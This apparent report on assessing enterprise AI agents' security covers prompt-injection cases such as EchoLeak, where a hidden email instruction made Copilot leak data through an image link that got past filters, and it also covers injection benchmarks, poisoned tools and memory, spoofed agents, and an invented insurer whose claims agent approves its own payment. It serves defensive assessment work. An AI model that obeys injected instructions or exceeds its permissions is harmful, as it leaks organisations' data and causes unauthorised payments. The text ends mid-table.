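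Attacks on agents can also scale more easily than attacks on employees, because copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses, while employees vary in what they will believe. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it, though this would require the attack to work every time. Agents are easier to test than staff, because a company can run the same fake attack against a test copy hundreds of times without annoying employees.

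### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found the best-known example, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

The email contained instructions for Copilot but was worded as an ordinary request to its recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details out. One Microsoft safeguard removed outside links and another blocked unapproved websites, but the researchers found a form of link that the first did not remove and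 an approved Microsoft service that would pass on the request.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

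An assessor who inspected a client's sign-in rules and file permissions that spring could have found nothing wrong. Tighter permissions would have reduced what Copilot could leak, but the employee's own files would still have been at risk. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. An assessor can ask whether the client has and uses such an option, although using it means Copilot will miss relevant emails from customers and suppliers.

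Monitoring might have missed a related attack called ShadowLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email made ChatGPT's research agent look for sensitive messages in a Gmail inbox and send them to an attacker's website. The agent runs on the provider's servers, so the request to that website might never appear in the records of the employee's browser or computer. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

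### How often attacks succeed now

The best current models resist most known attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

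These low figures depend on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also reported a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, or 18 with Anthropic's additional detectors switched on. Against Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, it succeeded in only seven without the detectors, so a client shouldn't assume that the newest model is the most resistant. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the target system this well or get so many attempts unnoticed.

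*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
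| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Claude models did best in the results Anthropic published, while Google's models did best in PromptArmor's results. The two benchmarks used different attacks and mostly different model versions, and each company had a commercial interest in its results. Given the margins of error, the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be due to chance. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model is a security decision. An assessor should record which model each agent uses and ask who would repeat the tests if the supplier changed the model.

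Even a very low attack success rate leaves some risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The company therefore has to consider what a hijacked agent could do.

### Limiting the damage

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic controls. Probabilistic controls, such as a filter for injected instructions, catch only some attacks. Deterministic controls apply a fixed rule outside the model, so the rule holds even if an injected instruction changes what the agent tries to do. For example, a network rule might let the invoice agent contact only the company's bank.

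The Forum also describes the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find something valuable and send it out. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, opens contracts and sends emails. Removing any one of them would block this kind of theft, but might also stop the agent from doing its job. An agent that can't communicate externally could also still do other damage, such as deleting records if it had permission to.

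CaMeL, a design the Forum mentions, is meant to leave the agent more freedom. It turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. The company could then set a rule that no bank account number from an incoming invoice may enter the supplier database without approval. CaMeL can't verify the number, but it would still enforce the rule if the model treated the invoice as genuine.

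An assessor can first identify which agents have all three parts of the trifecta, then check what fixed rule limits each of those agents. If an agent is limited only by a filter or a line in its instructions, the company has a gap in its controls.

### Tools from outside

Many agents connect to outside data and software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server offers the agent a set of tools, describes what each one does and returns the results as text. The agent reads the descriptions and the results, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run harmful code.

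Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that lists a company's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker makes the tool's output suggest a follow-up action. The agent mistakes the suggestion for part of the workflow and carries it out with its own credentials, perhaps deleting a project. The company's usual software review could have approved the tool, because the harmful suggestion arrived later as data.

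The assessor should ask who can change each tool, including its description and results, and whether the company would notice a change. One safeguard is a list of approved tools with fixed, digitally signed versions, each tested in an isolated environment before it receives real data. Fixing the version offers little protection if the tool runs on the supplier's server, where the supplier can change it at any time. For those tools, the company also needs to limit what the agent can do after reading a result. The Forum notes that MCP's safeguards depend on how carefully each company implements them, so an assessor shouldn't treat the use of MCP as evidence of security.

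### Memory that carries bad content forward

An agent with lasting memory can store an attacker's claim and act on it weeks later. Suppose an invoice contains the sentence "Head office has verified this supplier's new bank account", and the agent saves it as a fact. The next month, an employee asks whether a payment to that account is safe. The agent replies that head office has verified it, and the employee approves the payment. Sotiropoulos describes a similar case, in which a poisoned memory leads a finance employee to approve a fraudulent payment.

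The delay makes the attack hard to investigate. The original invoice may be gone, and the payment request that triggered the fraud may contain nothing suspicious. Restarting the agent or changing its password wouldn't help if the false entry stayed in its memory. Restoring a backup would work only if the company knew when the entry arrived.

The assessor should ask what can write to the agent's memory, and whether staff can trace an entry to its source and delete it. The control is to check content before the agent stores it, record its source and date, keep each user's memory separate and set entries to expire. The assessor can test this by putting a harmless false statement in a document, asking the agent to read it and, a week later, asking a question that depends on the statement. If the agent repeats the statement as fact, the owner should be able to find and remove the entry.

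### Trust between agents

Agents that work together exchange requests and results, often without a person reading them. Sotiropoulos describes how an attacker could copy the public description of a genuine agent and use it to register a fake. Other agents would then send the fake privileged instructions. If each agent has to prove its identity and sign its messages, the fake can't take part. Companies already use these methods between ordinary programs, so this part of the problem has an existing control to extend.

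But a signature doesn't show that a message is true. Suppose an agent that reads invoices has accepted a hidden instruction and tells the payment agent that a $40,000 invoice has passed every check. The message is authentic, and the payment agent has no reason to doubt it. Errors can also spread this way without an attacker. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network.

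The assessor should therefore ask what the receiving agent checks before it acts, besides who sent the message. For the $40,000 invoice, the payment agent could look up the order instead of relying on the first agent's message. A cap on the number or value of payments per hour would limit the damage from an error that both agents missed. The assessor can test these controls by sending a false but properly signed message from a test agent.

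### Inherited weaknesses or a new problem?

Security writers disagree about whether such risks need new kinds of control. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hale (2026) also favours reframing familiar ideas in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*. On the other side, Cooke (2026) argues in *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* that autonomy brings new risks, and Vishal Salvi notes in TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity must evolve for the age of AI agents* that security teams have long assumed that systems follow defined rules.

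The case for good basic security is that an agent can do harm only through the access it has, and that organisations already know how to limit access, isolate software and monitor it. If both claims are true, a hijacked agent in a well-run company shouldn't be able to do much harm.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the fullest case for redesign. Its premises are that harm can come from a combination of steps that the company permits individually, and that existing access systems can't evaluate combinations. These systems check one request and one account at a time, without accounting for what the agent did earlier, and can only allow or refuse.

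Suppose the invoice agent deals with two rival suppliers, Alder and Birch. Alder hides an instruction in its invoice for the agent to include Birch's prices in its reply. The agent is allowed to read Birch's contract, because it also processes Birch's invoices, and it is allowed to email Alder. Both actions pass their checks, but nobody authorised the agent to tell Alder what Birch charges. A data loss prevention rule might not recognise a price in an email's text.

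Supporters of basic security can fairly reply that the agent had too much access. It needs only Alder's contract to check Alder's invoice, so the company could give it credentials for one supplier at a time. The attack would then fail at the first step, and the company wouldn't need a system to evaluate sequences of actions.

But that remedy fails if the company asks a purchasing agent to compare both suppliers' quotes and negotiate with Alder, because the agent must read Birch's price and write to Alder within one task. The company needs a rule that depends on what the agent has already read, such as holding its messages to Alder for review once it has opened Birch's quote. Tallam's design supports such rules, and can also alter a request or narrow the agent's permissions partway through a task. Someone still has to decide what the agent may reveal. Telling Alder "We have a cheaper offer"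 discloses something about Birch, but the buyer may want Alder to know it.

EchoLeak gives each side some support. Reddy and Gujral match every step of the attack to controls already in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, including least privilege and limits on where information may flow. Microsoft could have stopped this version of the attack by fixing its link filter or its list of approved services, which is ordinary security work. But one of the matching controls is input validation, which usually means checking that data has the expected format, and the format of a plain English email doesn't distinguish a harmless request from an attack.

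The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Tallam would build on existing access systems rather than replace them, and has so far tested only the core of the design, not a complete system under attack. The Frontier Model Forum says existing security frameworks were not designed for some agent risks, but it still recommends conventional controls on what agents can reach. Sotiropoulos likewise says Zero Trust still matters but "alone is not enough".

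For each agent, an assessor can ask whether narrower access would prevent the dangerous combination of steps. If so, the client should narrow access first, because it can probably do that with systems it already owns. If the task itself requires the combination, as the purchasing agent's does, managing existing permissions better won't remove the risk. The client then needs a rule that covers the whole sequence, a person who reviews the final step, or a different way to divide the work.

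## What would an assessment of one organisation look like?

The insurer in this example is invented, along with its staff, agents, test results and scores. It has 2,000 employees, uses Microsoft 365 and tells the assessor that it has 12 AI agents.

One agent handles small claims. It reads a claims mailbox and a document library, compares each claim with the customer's policy and proposes payments of up to 5,000 euros. A claims supervisor built it, and it runs on her account.

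Real insurers use agents for similar work. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that together process Australian claims for spoiled food worth up to 500 Australian dollars, with a person making every payment decision. But Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. Allianz says it registers every use of AI early and manages it until it is retired, while the invented insurer has no such register.

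### From 12 agents to 40

The assessor finds 40 agents, 28 of which (70%) the insurer had not declared. Seventeen of the 28 appear in the Power Platform inventory, six appear in sign-in logs, and five came up only in interviews. The claims agent is one of the 17, and the IT department had never heard of it. Ten of the 40 agents have no current owner.

The insurer's staff were not hiding anything. Centric Consulting, which sells readiness assessments, describes a client that said it had no oversharing problem, but reports then showed a large volume of overshared content.

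To judge the inventory, the assessor uses the FSI Agent Governance Framework (2026), a free set of checklists for US financial institutions that use Microsoft's agents. Following its *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, the assessor calculates the share of discovered agents that also appear in the official list. The insurer's share is 12 of 40, or 30%. The playbook's minimum is 95% for personal agents and 99.5% for high-risk ones.

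The playbook also warns of "reconciliation theater", in which a company compares its list only with agents already on it, a method that would give the insurer a score of 12 out of 12.

The framework has limits as a standard. It excludes non-US rules such as DORA, the European Union's law on IT risk in financial firms, so a European insurer would need a separate legal review. According to the version history, an AI model revised 52 of the framework's 78 controls in April 2026. The inventory playbook is also inconsistent, although the insurer in this assessment fails under both of its rules. The playbook states that a single missing agent halts the assessment, but its detailed test allows some missing agents if each has a repair ticket.

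### Eight staff controls

Before the workshop, the assessor asks for policies, access lists and logs. The framework's *Pre-Session Homework* covers 16 controls for the identity administrator, but gives pass criteria for only seven and none for agent identity. The assessor therefore writes the missing criteria and agrees on them with the insurer before collecting evidence.

The table applies the four-way test to the claims agent.

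| Control | Assumption about people | Evidence | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Someone is there to answer a prompt | The supervisor answered one prompt when she connected the agent, which has run unattended since | Exists but fails for agents | Give the agent its own account and a short-lived credential |
| Conditional Access | Every account belongs to a member of staff | One policy covers "all users", and none covers agents | Works after adjustment | Add policies for agents' accounts |
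| Access review | The reviewer knows who uses the account | A manager approved the supervisor's access, unaware that an agent also used it | Works after adjustment | Review each agent separately |
| Separation of duties | Clerks propose payments and supervisors approve them | The agent approved its own proposal in a test | Works after adjustment | Remove the agent's right to approve, and reject approvals from the proposing account |
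| Sensitivity labels | Someone who reads a confidential file will take care when writing notes | The agent copied medical details into the claims system, which has no labels | Exists but fails for agents | Limit who can read the summaries |
| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Staff send data out by email | The rule recognised a fictional medical record in the agent's email but only recorded it | Works unchanged, but not switched on | Turn on blocking |
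| Audit log | The account name shows who acted | One night's log has 212 actions, all under the supervisor's name | Works after adjustment | Log the agent under its own account |
| Incident response | Staff can phone the account's user | In a drill, staff could stop the agent only by locking the supervisor out too | Works after adjustment | Write and practise a way to stop each agent |

None of the eight controls is absent, since all of them are staff controls. A separate check of agent risks finds one missing control, a limit on what the agent might do if a claimant's email contained hidden instructions.

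### The payment test

The claims manager tells the assessor that the agent only proposes payments and that a supervisor approves each one. Payment records from the past three months support this. An assessor who relied only on the interview and the records would pass the control.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) describes three methods for assessing US government requirements. An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview people, or test a control by using it under set conditions and comparing the actual and expected results.

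The assessor sets up a test copy of the agent and the payment system. The agent proposes a payment of 50 euros on a fictional claim, and the assessor then tells the agent to approve it. The payment system should reject the agent's approval, but it accepts it. The log records that the supervisor approved the payment at 10:42, when she was in the workshop.

The payment system had never checked whether the same account both proposed and approved a payment. It relied on job roles to keep the two steps separate, since clerks could not approve payments and supervisors did not propose them. The agent proposes payments like a clerk but has a supervisor's permissions, so only its written instructions had kept it from approving its own proposals.

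Microsoft (2026) lists the use of a builder's credentials among ten mistakes it sees in real organisations. Maester's *MT.1118*, one of a set of automated tests for Microsoft settings, detects the same mistake and rates it as medium severity. That rating can't reflect what a particular builder is allowed to do, and the mistake would matter much less if the builder could only read information that isn't sensitive.

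Some published "tests" would not have found the problem. In the framework's *Control 1.11*, verification of Conditional Access begins with the administrator opening a series of pages to check that policies, agents and log entries appear. These steps are examinations rather than tests, as Ross and Pillitteri define the terms.

### Why the obvious fix fails

Administrators can stop builders from lending their credentials to agents in a given environment, a separate space for building and running agents. But Microsoft warns that all tools used by agents there will then require a signed-in user, and that agents running in the background will fail. The claims agent starts when an email arrives, so this setting would stop it from working.

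A better fix is to give the agent its own account that can read one mailbox and one library, and propose payments but not approve them. The insurer can then block builders' credentials in the environments where staff use agents interactively.

However, the "all users" policy that covers the supervisor's account would not cover the agent's new account under Microsoft's rules, so the insurer has to put a policy for the new account in place first.

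The insurer can also use sign-in prompts as a control, because agents can't respond to them. The framework has a template for financial transactions that requires a new sign-in every 15 minutes with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key. If the payment system signs staff in through Entra, the insurer could apply this rule to approvals. An agent that regained a supervisor's permissions still couldn't complete the sign-in, because it can't touch the key.

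### Scoring the findings

The workshop participants rate each finding from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two ratings.

| Finding | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claims agent runs on its builder's account | 4 | 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Hidden instructions could redirect the claims agent | 3 | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| The inventory is incomplete | 4 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
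| The DLP rule does not block anything | 3 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Staff can't stop an agent cleanly | 2 | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Ten agents have no current owner | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Claim summaries lose their labels | 4 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

These scores are only a rough guide. Like maturity levels, the ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning, as Krisper explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). In his example, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix ranks the weekly leak as the greater risk, but the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week.

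The insurer's scores have the same weakness. Suppose a likelihood of 4 means once every two years, 3 once every five years and 2 once every 20 years. Suppose also impacts of 3, 4 and 5 mean losses of €10,000, €100,000 and €1 million.

| Finding | Score | Estimated loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's account | 20 | 1 million euros every 2 years | 500,000 euros |
| Incomplete inventory | 12 | 10,000 euros every 2 years | 5,000 euros |
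| DLP rule | 12 | 100,000 euros every 5 years | 20,000 euros |
| No clean way to stop an agent | 10 | 1 million euros every 20 years | 50,000 euros |

By these estimates, the builder's account costs 100 times as much as the incomplete inventory, but its score is less than twice as high. One of the two findings that score 12 costs four times as much as the other, and the finding that scores 10 costs more than either.

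Krisper recommends replacing ratings with ranges and probabilities. That would make the insurer state its assumptions, but the numbers would still be guesses because the insurer has no history of losses from agents. The ratings are good enough to separate the most serious findings from the least serious, but not to choose between findings rated 10 and 12.

Adding ratings together can mislead too. Cyber Advisors' *Agentic AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a consultancy's checklist, gives up to two points in each of ten categories and counts a total of 15 or more as "strong readiness". An agent could score zero for both least privilege and human approval of risky actions and still reach 16.

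### Why the inventory comes first

The assessor puts the inventory first in the plan because other work depends on it, even though it scores 12 and the builder's account scores 20. Each score is an estimate only of the harm a problem might cause if nobody fixed it.

The claims agent was not on the list, so nobody reviewed its access or wrote a policy for it. If the insurer fixed only this agent, another department could connect a new one to a supervisor's account, and no one would know. A policy to block all unapproved agents would stop some unlisted ones, but not those that run on employees' accounts.

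The discovery work has produced 40 names. The organisation still has to record each agent's owner, account, data and tools, and keep the list complete. This work would belong in the "First" phase of Microsoft's workshop.

Published advice differs on what to do first. Obsidian Security starts with discovery because "policy without an inventory is fiction". The FSI framework's five starting priorities leave out the inventory and begin with Microsoft's managed environments, which more than 15 of its other controls require. Both put first the work that other tasks depend on, so an insurer that already has managed environments can reasonably start with the inventory. Centric Consulting advises clients to order work by risk rather than ease, which helps guard against moving a task to the front because it is quick and then claiming that everything else depends on it.

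But the insurer can't wait for a complete list before dealing with the builder's account. On the day of the test, it turns off the agent's ability to approve payments. This takes a few minutes and removes the worst danger while the permanent fix is under way.

### The plan

| Deadline | Work | Person responsible | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Complete the inventory and compare it with Microsoft's records every week | Head of IT | Create a harmless unlisted agent and see whether the next comparison finds it |
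| 30 days | Find owners for the ten agents or switch them off | Chief operating officer | Delete a test employee who owns a test agent, and see whether someone takes over within five working days |
| 30 days | Move the claims agent to its own account, with a Conditional Access policy already in force | Identity manager | Repeat the 50-euro payment test, then mark the test agent as high-risk and request a new token |
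| 30 days | Let the agent propose payments only to bank accounts already on file | Claims director | Submit a fictional claim with a hidden instruction to pay a different account |
| 90 days | Turn on DLP blocking | Data protection manager | Have the agent email the fictional medical record again |
| 90 days | Require a new sign-in with a security key for payment approvals | Finance director | Sign in, wait 20 minutes and try to approve a payment |
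| 90 days | Write a procedure for stopping each agent | Head of security operations | Ask the night shift, without warning, to stop a test agent |
| 90 days | Extend Conditional Access to all other agents | Identity manager | Request access with an unapproved test agent |
| One year | Review every agent's access each quarter | Department heads | Try to use a permission that a reviewer has removed |
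| One year | Limit who can read claim summaries | Claims director | Sign in as an employee from another department and search for one |

The test with the deleted employee comes from the framework's *Verification & Testing* guide to inventories, and the five-day limit is the inventory playbook's deadline for high-risk agents. The insurer can use Microsoft's newer workflow templates to reduce the number of agents that lose their owners or sponsors in future, because the templates transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves.

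Sources disagree about which licences the Conditional Access work requires. According to Entra Diff's *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), Agent 365 with Microsoft 365 E3 is enough, but Centric Consulting says that Agent 365 generally requires the more expensive E5. An insurer with E3 should get a written answer from Microsoft in the first week, because a late purchase could delay the claims agent's move.

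The label problem scored lowest, so the insurer can leave it for up to a year, but it accepts the risk in the meantime. Centric Consulting recommends giving every accepted risk an owner and a closing date. The claims director therefore signs for this risk, and the plan records its closing date.

The person who makes a fix shouldn't be the only one to test it. The inventory playbook requires three different people to sign off each round of checks, and the second has to repeat at least one test of each type. Completeness checks are weekly for high-risk agents and quarterly for personal agents. If a group of checks fails twice in a row, the company has to run it more often until it passes twice.

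Each retest should have an expected result set in advance. For the payment test, the system must refuse the approval, and the log must name the agent, not the supervisor. If the system refuses but the log still names the supervisor, the insurer has restored the separation of duties, but the audit log finding stays open.

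## How common are the gaps, and do assessments find them in time?

The insurer example is invented, so it can't show how often real organisations have such gaps. Most published figures come from surveys that security companies paid for, and some have changed meaning as people repeated them.

### Where four popular figures come from

Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), a market research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and reported in March 2026 that 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI agents "for cybersecurity tasks" (ETR, 2026). Within a week, its chief strategist quoted the figure without those three words (SiliconANGLE, *Security buyers push back on tool sprawl*, 2026). In May, CIO.com's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026) applied the figure to AI agents in general.

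ETR also found that only 3% of organisations have broad agent-specific controls, while 20% said they had none. The other 77% may have had some controls, or may not have known. The 37% leaves out agents that pay invoices or answer customers. So the 37% and the 3%, which people often quote together, don't show that almost everyone with agents has left them unprotected.

Another widely cited figure is that only 18% of organisations are highly confident that their identity systems can manage agents. A further 35% are moderately confident. Both figures come from a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 285 IT and security professionals, conducted in September and October 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells identity software.

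The Alliance ran a similar survey in January 2026 for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 17% of the 228 respondents were very confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access, and 40% were moderately confident. The results of the two surveys are close, but the first summary stresses that only 18% are highly confident, while the second reports that 57% have "moderate or high confidence". A third summary, Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI*, groups moderate confidence with low confidence. The headlines are therefore hard to compare without the full range of answers.

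ADAPT's *75% of CISOs unprepared for secure AI adoption* reports that 75% of Australian security chiefs feel unprepared to adopt AI securely. The figure comes from a 2025 event that more than 150 security chiefs attended. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* later used it in an argument about agents, although the original question wasn't about agents. Datacom, an IT services company, surveyed more than 500 Australian leaders, and its *Are Australian organisations as cyber-ready as they think?* reports that 75% said they had good visibility into cyber risk and the resources to manage an attack. Both results can be true, because a company can feel ready for ordinary attacks but unready for AI.

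The last figure is the hardest to trace. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Both numbers probably come from a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) describes a Gravitee survey of 750 senior technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom, but does not give the identity figures or the question behind them. Otsuka and colleagues say the remaining organisations use inherited human credentials. That would be true only if each organisation used a single method, and many use several.

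### Why similar questions get different answers

Estimates of how many organisations have had an incident involving an agent range from about 20% to 88%. The lowest is from NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for agents, and the highest is from Gravitee. *The agent security gap* presents a VentureBeat survey from June 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two more surveys. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes the one for Zenity. The other was for Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, and the Alliance published those results in April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

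| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | About 160 | A breach directly attributable to an agent | One in five |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| VentureBeat | 107 | An incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token | 418 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
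| Gravitee | 750 | A security or privacy incident, "experienced, or suspected", in the past year | 88% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the range. A breach is more serious than an incident, and a suspicion may turn out to be nothing. Gravitee's respondents also described agents acting on outdated information, which many companies would record as errors rather than security incidents. In the Token survey, no respondent reported an incident without a material effect on the business. Small incidents are usually more common than serious ones, so respondents may have forgotten or left out the small ones.

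Questions about agent identity vary in a similar way.

| Survey | What the organisation says it does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Figure that Otsuka and colleagues repeat | Treats agents as independent identities | 21.9% |
| VentureBeat | Gives every agent its own managed identity with limited access | 32% |
| Baron | Gives an agent its own dedicated identity, among other methods | 36% |
| Survey reported by SecureWorld | Requires unique identities and enforces the requirement | 54.5% |

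The last row comes from SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. Another 32.2% in that survey said they had the requirement in writing but did not enforce it consistently. VentureBeat's wording is stricter because a single agent on a shared key would make "every agent" false. Baron's respondents could choose several answers, so some of the 36% are also among the 43% who use shared accounts.

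Questions about missing controls show the same effect. ETR found that 20% had no agent-specific security controls. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 25% had no AI-specific controls. Arkose Labs reports that 57% had no formal governance controls for agents, but a company without a formal governance programme could still restrict an agent's permissions carefully.

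Fewer surveys cover data controls. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by the security company Check Point in which 15% of respondents had deployed and enforced data loss prevention specifically for AI. Some of the other 85% may have general data loss prevention rules that also cover an AI assistant.

### What respondents can tell a researcher

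A security manager can reliably report whether the company has a written policy for agents, but not how many unregistered agents it has. In the Token survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If every respondent was asked both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents.

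Those answers don't necessarily conflict, because a company that searches well will find more agents. The press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents were counting agents they had already found, so a company that had never looked would have answered no.

Summaries also tend to make answers sound more definite than they were. Baron's executive summary says 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish people's actions from agents' actions. In the full results, 32% could do so "very clearly", and the 68% includes everyone who gave a weaker answer. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" and 8% said they never did. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count every answer except "never".

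Some of Baron's respondents gave inconsistent answers. 18% said their organisation used no agents, but only 15% said it used none in production, though everyone in the first group should also be in the second. The difference is about seven people, too few to affect the results much, but it suggests that some respondents were unsure what counts as an agent or as production.

Survey results also depend on the respondents' jobs. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* surveyed 292 executives and 492 workers and found that executives' confidence did not match how employees used agents. Most of the other surveys asked only managers or specialists, who may not know what an accounts department has built for itself.

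In all four Alliance surveys with published methods, the sponsor paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's staff analysed the answers. The headline often matches the sponsor's product. Token sells discovery and its survey's headline is about unknown agents, while Zenity sells monitoring of what agents do and its survey's headline is about agents that exceed their permissions. Sponsorship affects which questions are included and which results reach the press, though it doesn't make the answers false.

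The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses random sampling, and DSIT, the department behind it, has no product to promote. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, many other surveys rely on online responses or on larger organisations that employ security specialists. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a page on an advice site for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks. The survey asked about AI in general, so it gives no figure for agents, but it shows how different the results are when a survey includes small firms.

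The surveys are good evidence that many organisations lack a complete inventory and let agents share accounts, because they had different sponsors and wording but produced similar findings. The exact percentages are unreliable.

### Measurements from real systems

Scans avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a manager remembers. Orca Security collected data from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that 56% of the organisations that had adopted AI had agent-building software in production, and 29.5% had stored at least one AI credential insecurely.

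This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, although all the organisations in the data use Orca's product and may differ from those that don't. An insecure credential might also belong to an ordinary program that calls an AI model, not to an agent. Woo reports that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remain unpatched, but does not explain whether the count includes closed alerts. If it excludes them, and Orca closes an alert when a customer installs the fix, almost every alert counted would be unpatched by definition.

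The scans of overshared files provide similar evidence about data controls, with similar limits. No public audit office appears to have published comparable results from testing agents' access across many organisations.

### Whether assessments prevent incidents

No published study appears to measure whether organisations that have their controls assessed go on to have fewer agent-related incidents. The case for assessments therefore rests on the faults they can find and on the assumption that clients fix them. That case is reasonable, but it doesn't justify promising that an assessment will reduce incidents by a specific amount.

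A simple comparison of assessed and unassessed organisations would be misleading. *Cyber dangers of agents and vibe coding*, from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales, summarises UK research in which organisations that had already had an incident were more likely to assess their suppliers' security. If the same is true of assessments before agents are deployed, the assessed group will include more organisations with past incidents, and assessments could look harmful. Companies that can afford an assessment can probably also afford better security staff, which could make assessments look more effective than they are. But those staff may also detect incidents that other companies miss, which would make the assessed group look worse.

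A fairer study would randomly choose which companies waiting for an assessment go first, then scan both groups six months later. Microsoft and its partners already have the waiting clients and the scanning tool. The study could count the gaps still open, since serious incidents may be too rare to compare over six months.

Public accounts of agent-related incidents seldom record whether anyone had assessed the system beforehand. No well-documented case lets researchers compare the scope of an earlier agent assessment with the fault that followed, which makes it hard to learn from breaches what assessors tend to miss. The lack of cases doesn't show that assessed systems are safe, because companies have little reason to publish an assessment that missed something.

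Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed an intrusion that began after an employee adopted an outside AI tool. According to Akeyless' *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey*, malware compromised the tool's supplier, and the attacker then used the tool's overly broad OAuth permission to reach Vercel's internal systems. Even a thorough review of the agents Vercel had built could have missed this risk, unless it also covered the tools that staff had connected themselves.

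### Questionnaire, scan or live test

The incidents in earlier sections provide another way to judge the methods. The verdicts below are estimates of what a customer's assessor, or Amazon's own assessor in Kiro's case, could have found before the fault became public.

| Fault | Questionnaire | Configuration scan | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
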